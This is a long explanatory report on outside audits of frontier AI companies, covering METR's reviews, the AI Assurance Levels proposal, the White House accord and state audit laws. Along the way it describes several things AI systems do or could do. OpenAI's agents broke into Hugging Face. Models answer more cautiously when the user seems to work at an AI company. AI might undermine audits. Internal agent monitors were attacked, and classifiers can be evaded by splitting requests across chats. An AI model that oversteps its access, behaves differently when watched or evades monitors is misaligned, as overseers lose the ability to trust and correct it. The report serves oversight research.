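The voluntary arrangement has also led to some unusually frank disclosures. OpenAI published the six-hour jailbreak and UK AISI's warning about GPT-5.6, though neither helps its sales. A company might be more reluctant to report weaknesses if it expected a fine for each one. Voluntary access has spread too. UK AISI announced closer partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026.

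OpenAI argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, because no state can match the expertise and access required. This is part of its push for a single national regime, which would also spare the company from dealing with many different state rules.

Gaps in publication are the easiest of these problems to fix. People without access can only examine the documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compared companies' cards for transparency and verifiability without testing any model. Such a reader can't tell from the safeguards section of the Astra card whether UK AISI tested Astra's safeguards and OpenAI left out the result, or whether no test took place. The institutes could remove that doubt without helping attackers by publishing a short notice for each major release,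 giving the version they tested, the access they had, the hours they spent and whether they checked the final configuration.

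## METR's reviews of developers' own reports

The UK and US institutes ran their own attacks on the safeguards. In another kind of audit, the developer runs the tests and an outsider judges whether the developer's method and reasoning support its conclusion. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published six such reviews of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work between October 2025 and November 2026.

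Donors fund METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A developer therefore can't withhold a fee over an unwelcome verdict, though it can decline to invite METR back.

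This puts METR between the top two grades on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for who controls the auditor, since the auditee doesn't pay METR but does decide whether to give it access. However, a review that relies on records the company controls gets only a 1 on their scale for evidence, so its overall grade can't be higher than 1.

### Retraining gpt-oss to do harm

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Refusals and account bans offer little protection for such a model, because an attacker can retrain it on a private computer until it stops refusing. OpenAI's robustness claim was therefore that even after hostile retraining, the model would stay below "High" capability in two areas, biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models need stronger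 safeguards.

OpenAI tested the claim by training the model as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company's paper on the method, calls this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating a threat and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden string.

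*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. Since o3 doesn't reach High, the argument is that gpt-oss shouldn't either. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and accepted that conclusion.

The comparison is reliable only if the judgement about o3 was sound, and that judgement was a close call in biology. METR (2025) notes in its review of the method that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, so the judgement depended heavily on that benchmark.

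OpenAI showed METR an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a retrained version of o4-mini. The transcripts came from this earlier model because the draft had only preliminary results, none of them for gpt-oss. METR and other outside reviewers also met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI would consider recommendations about drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests only if they concerned catastrophic risk and it could carry them out within 14 business days.

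METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI implemented eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI's model card gives nine. The difference is probably the one urgent request that METR classed as only partly addressed.

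Some of the advice clearly improved the work. The further checks METR requested on ProtocolQA showed that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed the test and reran every model on it. OpenAI also added biology protocols with deliberate errors to the retraining data, so that the attack trained the model in the skill on which the verdict depended. It published refusal data too, which help readers tell whether a retrained model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it still refused.

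OpenAI only partly met METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Without this information, an outsider can't tell how close gpt-oss came to being called High or confirm that OpenAI set the thresholds before it saw the scores.

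METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review the post before publication. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions but led to one material edit. While discussing OpenAI's response on the thresholds, the one urgent point still in dispute, METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats drafts as confidential. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote, and readers would not otherwise know about it.

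### What METR took on trust

METR does not report retraining the model itself or re-running OpenAI's tests. It had to accept that OpenAI retrained the model as described, that the published scores came from gpt-oss-120b, and that OpenAI set its internal thresholds before it had the results. Nothing suggests that any of this was false.

Honest error is the more likely problem, because hostile retraining is a kind of attack, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, as happened with many image classifiers. A reviewer can notice a missing step in a written description of the method, but a badly tuned training run is much harder to spot. When METR gave its advice, the only transcripts it had seen were from o4-mini.

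Outsiders have an unusual way to check OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss, since anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and try the retraining again. But OpenAI can't recall the weights if someone succeeds, and an outsider who fails proves little without OpenAI's data and training software. The claim also covers only attackers with limited resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then releases the result for others to build on, a case OpenAI's threat model leaves out.

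When METR evaluated GPT-5, also in 2025, it tried to make some of this trust explicit by giving OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. The answers resemble the written representations that financial auditors collect from management, and they have the same limits as evidence.

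### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly concern risks other than robustness, but they raise the same problem of evidence. In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company gave METR both redacted and unredacted versions of its draft for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both versions can check whether the public one gives a fair impression of the private one, which nobody else outside the company can do.

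A reviewer can also reject part of a report without running any tests. Anthropic's February 2026 report had a section on the danger that AI might automate AI research, and it drew on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR (2026) found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected that the argument didn't account for AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it.

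The August 2026 report shows why access to the private version matters. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one of the company's main indicators.

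The public sentence was accurate on that indicator, since a factor of 1.97 is less than 2. But readers could not tell how close the figure was to 2, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

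### The November assessment and its redactions

METR published that review alongside a larger study of its own, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, internal surveys and analyses, and about 15 interviews with staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

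Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though factors of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained points on it about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% interval for this ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but as Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

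Each point on such a line needs a score and a date. For an unreleased model, METR used the date on which most Anthropic employees could use it, so Anthropic supplied both the score and the date. If two models were a year apart, dating the later one a month earlier would raise the slope by 9%. Unlike an auditor of the noisy-image classifier, METR couldn't re-run the benchmarks on a sample of models.

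METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the removed evidence included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress will speed up further. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

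METR reports that Anthropic did not want confidential details to help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, defended the redactions more fully in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said that Anthropic was still weighing the trade-off.

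This reason is serious, because if AI is behind most of the acceleration, an exact account of how Anthropic uses it would help every competitor. But it would also justify removing nearly everything of interest, since the evidence that best explains a company's speed is also the most useful to competitors trying to catch up. Anthropic alone decided which passages qualified for removal, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

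The redactions are a bigger problem here than they would be in a simpler audit. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have read the same material differently, so readers especially need a second opinion, but nobody can give one without Anthropic's permission. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

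METR's disclosure at least lets readers tell a heavily redacted case from a mild one. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text, whereas it could not state this in November. A regulator or a second evaluator could also read the full report in confidence and publish only whether it agreed. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

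### Staff as evidence

METR interviewed staff because records can't fully explain why research has sped up. One Anthropic researcher recalled that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

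The polls could be consistent with METR's factor of two. Suppose writing code takes 55% of the time between an idea and a result, and waiting for training runs takes the rest. Making the coding 12 times faster cuts the total to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, so the whole process goes about twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration AI had caused, and the scope of the interviews, which Anthropic had agreed in advance, excluded particularly sensitive topics.

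Interviews also depend on employees feeling free to answer. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined from outside. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

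Two of the three linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

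OpenAI disputes this. It told reporters that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter.

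The public record doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't given enough detail for an outsider to assess the alleged breach, and the researchers' account of what OpenAI told them rests on their word. A company must be able to act against an employee who leaks secrets, and it may have good reasons not to describe the secrets afterwards.

Much of the damage to an auditor's work is the same either way, though. Employees who don't know which disclosure could get them fired will probably say less, and the dismissed researchers warned of this effect on their former colleagues. An auditor shouldn't treat a lack of complaints in later interviews as evidence that nothing is wrong.

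Owotogbe and colleagues' list requires a written access policy. Such a policy would help if it stated who may speak to the auditor and about what, because both sides could then check an alleged breach against it. The auditor should also choose some of the interviewees, meet them without a manager present, and report how many requested interviews the company refused.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to work less with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. The relationship had therefore not visibly ended, though the testing may have taken place before the dismissals. METR had done the same kind of exercise at Anthropic in March. These exercises are much closer to a robustness audit than the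 reviews, because METR's own staff carried out the attacks.

### What a published review should disclose

*Audit Cards*, a 2025 paper by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, proposes that every published evaluation of an AI system carry a structured account of how it came about. They list six subjects for it:

- who the auditors are, with their expertise and conflicts of interest
- the scope of the evaluation
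- the methods
- the access and other resources the auditors had
- the integrity of the process, including any influence the developer had over it
- how others can review or challenge the findings

They compared existing evaluation reports with this list and found that most left out crucial context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access to the model. A reader of such a report can't tell whether the auditors had the full weights for a week or used a public chatbot for an afternoon.

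METR's gpt-oss review does well by this standard. It lists the documents OpenAI supplied, the limits on the recommendations, the nondisclosure agreement and the deleted passage. It is weaker on conflicts of interest. Its note on independence mentions the agreement but not the access and tokens that companies provide, which METR discloses on its home page. It also doesn't list which facts METR checked and which it accepted from OpenAI, so readers have to work this out from the description of the process.

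## AI Assurance Levels: a proposal to state how far an auditor relied on the company

Readers of METR's gpt-oss review had to work out for themselves how far the auditor relied on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes a standard scale that could make this explicit in audits of leading AI developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it. At AAL-4, the auditor should be able to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive it.

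Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, also launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) that month, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. The proposed audits cover more than robustness. They deal with intentional misuse, which includes claims about safeguards, as well as unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

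### The four levels

The scale builds on accountants' limited and reasonable assurance, but AAL-4 goes beyond both and borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several model versions, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents on one system | The auditor's own tests, limited attacks, interviews with key staff | Achievable | The company's statements are largely true |
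| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | Re-running a sample of internal tests, extensive attacks, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The internals of every model, the training data, and any system, process or decision | Continuous monitoring, accounts of computing use, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
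| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company, and its premises at short notice | Signed hardware records, tests of chips for tampering, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the monitoring itself | Possibly late 2027 | Nobody has found a new way round the checks or a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for general-purpose AI that is within a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain. In giving dates for the top two levels, they assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

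The biggest change between levels is that, from AAL-3 upwards, auditors look for deliberate omissions and false records. At the lower two levels they look for mistakes, such as a careless test or a written policy that staff don't follow, and though they may come across a lie, their methods aren't designed to find one. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, but it isn't enough when the stakes are very high and the person relying on it believes the company would exploit any chance to cheat. AAL-4 is for such cases, and the paper's example is the United States and China each checking that the other keeps to agreed safety standards.

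### One safeguard claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that its classifier blocks 95% of harmful hacking requests, because it blocked 1,900 of 2,000 in an internal test.

At AAL-1 the auditor sends its own requests through an interface on which it can switch the classifier off. Suppose it sends 300 harmful requests and gets no useful answer to 279 of them, or 93%, which is close enough to the company's 95% that chance could explain the gap. With the classifier off, the model itself refuses 240. The classifier therefore blocked only 39 of the 60 requests that the model would have answered, or 65%. The company's 95% may still be accurate, because a classifier can also block requests that the model would have refused anyway, but customers learn little from it about how much protection the classifier adds. The auditor still has to trust that the internal test happened as described, that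 customers get the same classifier at the same setting, and that no other product runs without it.

At AAL-2 the auditor can re-run a sample of the company's own test. If the classifier now blocks only 352 of 400 randomly chosen requests, or 88%, the claim fails. The auditor also looks for other test sets on which the classifier did worse, reads the release records, and asks engineers about who can change the blocking threshold. But the company still decides which records to hand over, and the auditor would probably not find out if someone had deleted a bad test run from the logs.

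AAL-2 also requires evidence that the audited model is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's answers, between the audited model and the one customers use. Similar tests have often failed to detect a compressed copy of a model. Signatures are even less useful for this claim, because the company can loosen the classifier without changing the model, and the paper notes that there has been little research on detecting such changes from outside. A more direct check is to send the same 300 requests through ordinary customer accounts. If only 246 of them fail to get a useful answer there, customers have weaker protection than the auditor saw. This check would be slow because the company bans accounts that send harmful requests.

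An auditor at AAL-3 no longer depends on what the company chooses to show it. It can list every route to the model, sample real traffic on each, and receive an automatic alert when someone changes the threshold. It also checks how the company uses its computing power. If the known models account for only 90% of the work the company's chips did in a month, the remaining 10% could include a copy of the model running without the classifier. The auditor still has to trust its own monitoring tools and the hardware they run on.

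At AAL-4 the auditor checks those too. Each server would produce a signed record of the model, classifier and threshold it was running. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, several audit teams would work separately, and employees could earn a reward for reporting a hidden copy.

Even then, the 95% figure would mean little if a single universal jailbreak got every request past the classifier. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on their own scale amounts to only "well-attested irrelevance" if the audit is badly designed, and the same is true of an AAL. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures of success and to test safeguards under strong attack.

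### Correct findings that mislead

An audit can be right about everything it examined and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and it usually happens because the auditor treated one part of the company as if it were the whole.

An AAL-1 audit covers a single system, but developers run many at once, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers and research models that only staff can use. A company that gets to pick the system will tend to offer the best-protected one, even if it doesn't mean to mislead anyone. Suppose the classifier on the public chatbot blocks 95% of harmful requests, and a looser one on a partner version blocks 20%. If a tenth of harmful requests go to the partner version, the company blocks 87.5% overall. But attackers can choose which version to use, so the 20% matters most.

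The configuration may also change after the audit, which the paper calls configuration drift. For example, if customers complain that the classifier blocks innocent questions, an engineer might raise the threshold, so that the classifier blocks 85% of harmful requests instead of 95%. The model is the same, and the audit report's numbers are still correct for what the auditor measured, but they no longer describe the product. New tools, a different system prompt, or a rule that sends some users to another model can have the same effect.

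Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole. For example, someone can split an attack across several chats so that a classifier that checks one chat at a time doesn't flag any of the steps. Good protection in one place can distract an auditor from poor protection elsewhere. Even if the classifier works well, a thief who copies the model's weights from a badly guarded research server can run the model without it.

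Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to name the model version, safety settings and product it depends on. A material change to any of these would automatically downgrade or suspend the conclusion pending review. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change. If every adjustment counted, the audit of a product that its developer alters weekly would almost never be in force, but if only a new model counted, a looser threshold in the safety settings would not trigger a review.

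### The Frontier Model Forum's three functions

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts third-party assessments by purpose in its report on them. Unlike the AI Assurance Levels, the report doesn't grade how far the assessor relied on the company.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may re-run tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning from results to conclusions. Re-running tests reveals the most because it can expose mistakes that would not show in a written account, such as an error in the testing code or a score that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. The Forum notes that assessors rarely repeat everything. They usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

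The Forum uses "robustness" to mean testing a safety claim by a method different from the developer's. The word here describes how well a finding holds up, rather than how well a system does, which is its meaning elsewhere. If a developer concludes from its own tests that a model can't plan a cyberattack, and METR reaches the same conclusion with different tasks, the finding is more robust, even if nobody has tried to jailbreak the model. The two meanings overlap because the Forum also counts adversarial testing of safeguards as robustness. A company that advertises an external "robustness assessment" may therefore mean a check of its findings or a test of its system.

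Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise it lacks. For example, a biologist might write test questions for the developer's staff to use. This can greatly improve the tests, but it isn't an audit. If the biologist later reviewed the results, they would be partly reviewing their own work.

These functions don't correspond to assurance levels. An auditor that sends its own harmful requests to the classifier is doing a robustness assessment, which is possible at AAL-1. Re-running the internal test is confirmation, which Brundage and colleagues place at AAL-2 because it needs the company's records. A reader would want to know both the function and the level.

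The Forum leaves developers largely in control. Developers may bring in assessors when, and in as much depth as, they judge most useful, and should give assessors "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, but the developer's own tests usually determine how far away a model is. It even allows the company's own staff to run open-ended robustness assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the original testing team.

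The Forum presents its report as a description of current practice, not a standard, and its concern about leaks is reasonable. Brundage and colleagues also want to protect secrets, but they would have the auditor treat an unjustified refusal of access as evidence against the company, a rule the Forum's report does not include.

### Whether anyone can reach AAL-3 and AAL-4

Brundage and colleagues concede much of this objection. In January they called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They propose starting with methods that need no new technology, such as vetting auditors thoroughly, dividing secrets among them, and placing them inside the company. US regulators already place staff inside nuclear plants and large banks.

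Auditors have since tried working inside AI companies on a small scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI that summer and had so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

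Both exercises were far from AAL-3, which takes several years and requires the authority to examine anything. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the AAL paper, recommend that such assessments run continuously and cover, at a minimum, how companies monitor their AI agents, what those agents may do, and whether models behave as intended. Their proposal would still let a developer refuse a request for a specific reason. A first attempt at AAL-3 could begin in early 2027, but nobody could complete a multi-year engagement by then.

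A long stay also makes it harder for auditors to remain independent. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people above all, but will find it hard to criticise staff if they share an office and Friday drinks with them. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues would use several auditors, require someone other than the auditee to pay them, and let an oversight body read the full reports and inspect the audit itself.

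The models' own behavior may also make auditing harder. In January the paper estimated that AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to undermine audits through sophisticated planning of their own. Krywko reports that in August the nonprofit Transluce found that frontier models answered somewhat differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. An embedded auditor who uses a staff account might therefore see slightly safer behavior than customers do.

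AAL-4 is harder because it requires showing that nothing is missing. Cryptographic proofs and signed hardware records can establish what a known server did, but they can't rule out an undisclosed server or an employee who left with the weights on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues add that cryptographic proofs need more research before they are efficient enough for practical use at scale. They hope that better accounts of computing use and rewards for whistleblowers will help reveal omissions, but accept that no system of checks gives an absolute guarantee. AAL-4 looks unlikely by late 2027.

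### One level for a whole company

An AAL combines duration, access, scope, methods and the auditor's independence into one level, but an audit can be strong on some of these and weak on others. METR's November assessment of Anthropic had the length, internal figures and staff interviews to suit AAL-2. But METR couldn't query the unreleased models, which even an AAL-1 auditor would normally do, so none of the four levels fits. Ghanem and Al-Bander's three separate grades would describe this mix better, although they don't measure how much the auditor could see.

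The scale also assumes that deeper access brings more confidence. Goyal and colleagues tested this by having an auditor's network detect lies by four large language models. Access to the first layer inside the model was crucial, but further layers added little. For kinds of lies absent from the network's training, more access didn't always help, though more computing power did. For the 95% claim, an auditor with thousands of extra queries might learn more than one with the weights but no time to use them. Weights would matter more for finding an attack that defeats the safeguard.

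Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the AAL paper, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that more sources of variance affect the results as an evaluation broadens from a model to a system and then to several interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. Reuel was not discussing assurance levels, but they probably have the same problem, since the higher levels are meant to give more confidence while covering more of the company.

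Brundage and colleagues reply that risks arise from the whole company, so a precise result about one part can be irrelevant. They want every report to list its scope and exclusions next to its level, and they call the AALs preliminary sketches for a future oversight body to refine. A simpler improvement would be to give each claim its own level. A company could then have AAL-2 for its classifier and AAL-1 for the security of its weights, so readers wouldn't apply the higher level to both.

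That oversight body would also have to stop companies from shopping around for an auditor that will give them a high level. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top rating for a package of loans would take it to a more compliant agency.

### Audits since January 2026

No developer or auditor appears to have published an audit at a stated AAL since the proposal came out. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, but they applied the label afterwards, and three of them work at METR. The label also fits only loosely, because METR judged a written argument, while the paper describes AAL-1 as a test of a particular system through its interface.

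METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, a page that lists its work, sorts its publications into risk assessments, reviews and evaluation reports. It marks individual evaluations "Partnership" or "No company involvement". These labels are useful but much coarser than an AAL.

The scale is less than a year old and the field has few shared rules of any kind, so the lack of audits labelled with a level doesn't show that the scale is unworkable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) found little agreement on how outsiders should carry out assessments, what they should cover or how they should disclose the results. AVERI doesn't intend to become a regular auditor, but Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*. The most useful pilot would have two teams audit the same company separately to see whether they assign the same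 level.

Stating an assurance level on every published audit would not account for audits that are never published. In METR's early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information. METR says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

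## US audit commitments and laws of 2026: access, payment and publication

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies commit to outside audits. This public commitment is harder to drop quietly than a place in METR's pilot. Three states also passed laws on outside audits that year, and members of Congress proposed more.

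### The White House accord

The accord has four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and its alignment (how closely it follows its developer's intentions) during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unprompted.
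2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". An analysis in the National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, which methods auditors should use, what they must report and whether anyone publishes the results. The board committee must ensure that problems get fixed, but the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious one. The four commitments don't entitle the auditor to any particular model or document.

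Whether the accord covers robustness depends on how an auditor reads the phrase "operating as intended". Suppose a company has a classifier that should screen every request for hacking help. One auditor could check the logs, confirm that the classifier screened every request, and conclude that it operates as intended. Another could reason that the classifier is intended to stop misuse, and so attack it and find a universal jailbreak within a day. Either audit would satisfy the accord, and the company could describe both in the same words.

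### Illinois, California and Virginia

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* names Illinois, California and Virginia. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills. Of the three states, only Illinois requires any company to be audited.

| | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Virginia (HB 797) |
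|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an auditor | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Nobody |
| What the developer must hand over | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes | SB 813 requires nothing | Nothing |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted audit report, within 30 days | The state's criteria for verifiers and a register of auditors; the audit report goes to the auditee | A study for legislators |
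| Cost of false statements | Up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one | An auditor can lose its state designation or registration | No rule |
| Start | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028; compulsory registration of auditors from 1 January 2029 | Study due by 1 November 2026 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack. Each year an outside auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with this part of the Act, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

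The developer writes the framework, so the audit mostly checks whether the developer follows its own plan. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits in the same way. If one developer promises to attack each new safeguard for ten hours and another promises a thousand hours, both can pass by doing what they promised. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess whether its safeguards work, but the Act sets no minimum for that testing.

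The Act may give an auditor one way to examine robustness itself, because the same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. If a company publishes a claim that its classifier blocks 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, an auditor checking compliance could reasonably want to re-run the test behind that figure. The Act doesn't specify whether the auditor can do so, so in practice it may depend on the audit contract.

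Access could also cause disputes. The Act refers to "materials", which clearly covers documents and probably test logs, but it doesn't mention queries to the model or access to its weights. A developer could argue that an auditor needs only records to check compliance with a written plan. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Such rules protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take the test prompts away will find it hard to repeat the test independently. EU notified bodies have an explicit right to run their own tests in some circumstances.

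The published report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor tested anything. But the developer may redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow. The state also receives a redacted copy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from its November assessment for similar reasons, and the Illinois Act would probably have allowed much of that redaction.

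The penalties are small, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. The same limit applies to a first failure to have an audit, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more. A company could therefore skip a serious audit once for no more than the price of having one, though the damage to its reputation would be larger. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, which would cover many honest mistakes, such as a robustness figure from an attack that nobody realised was weak.

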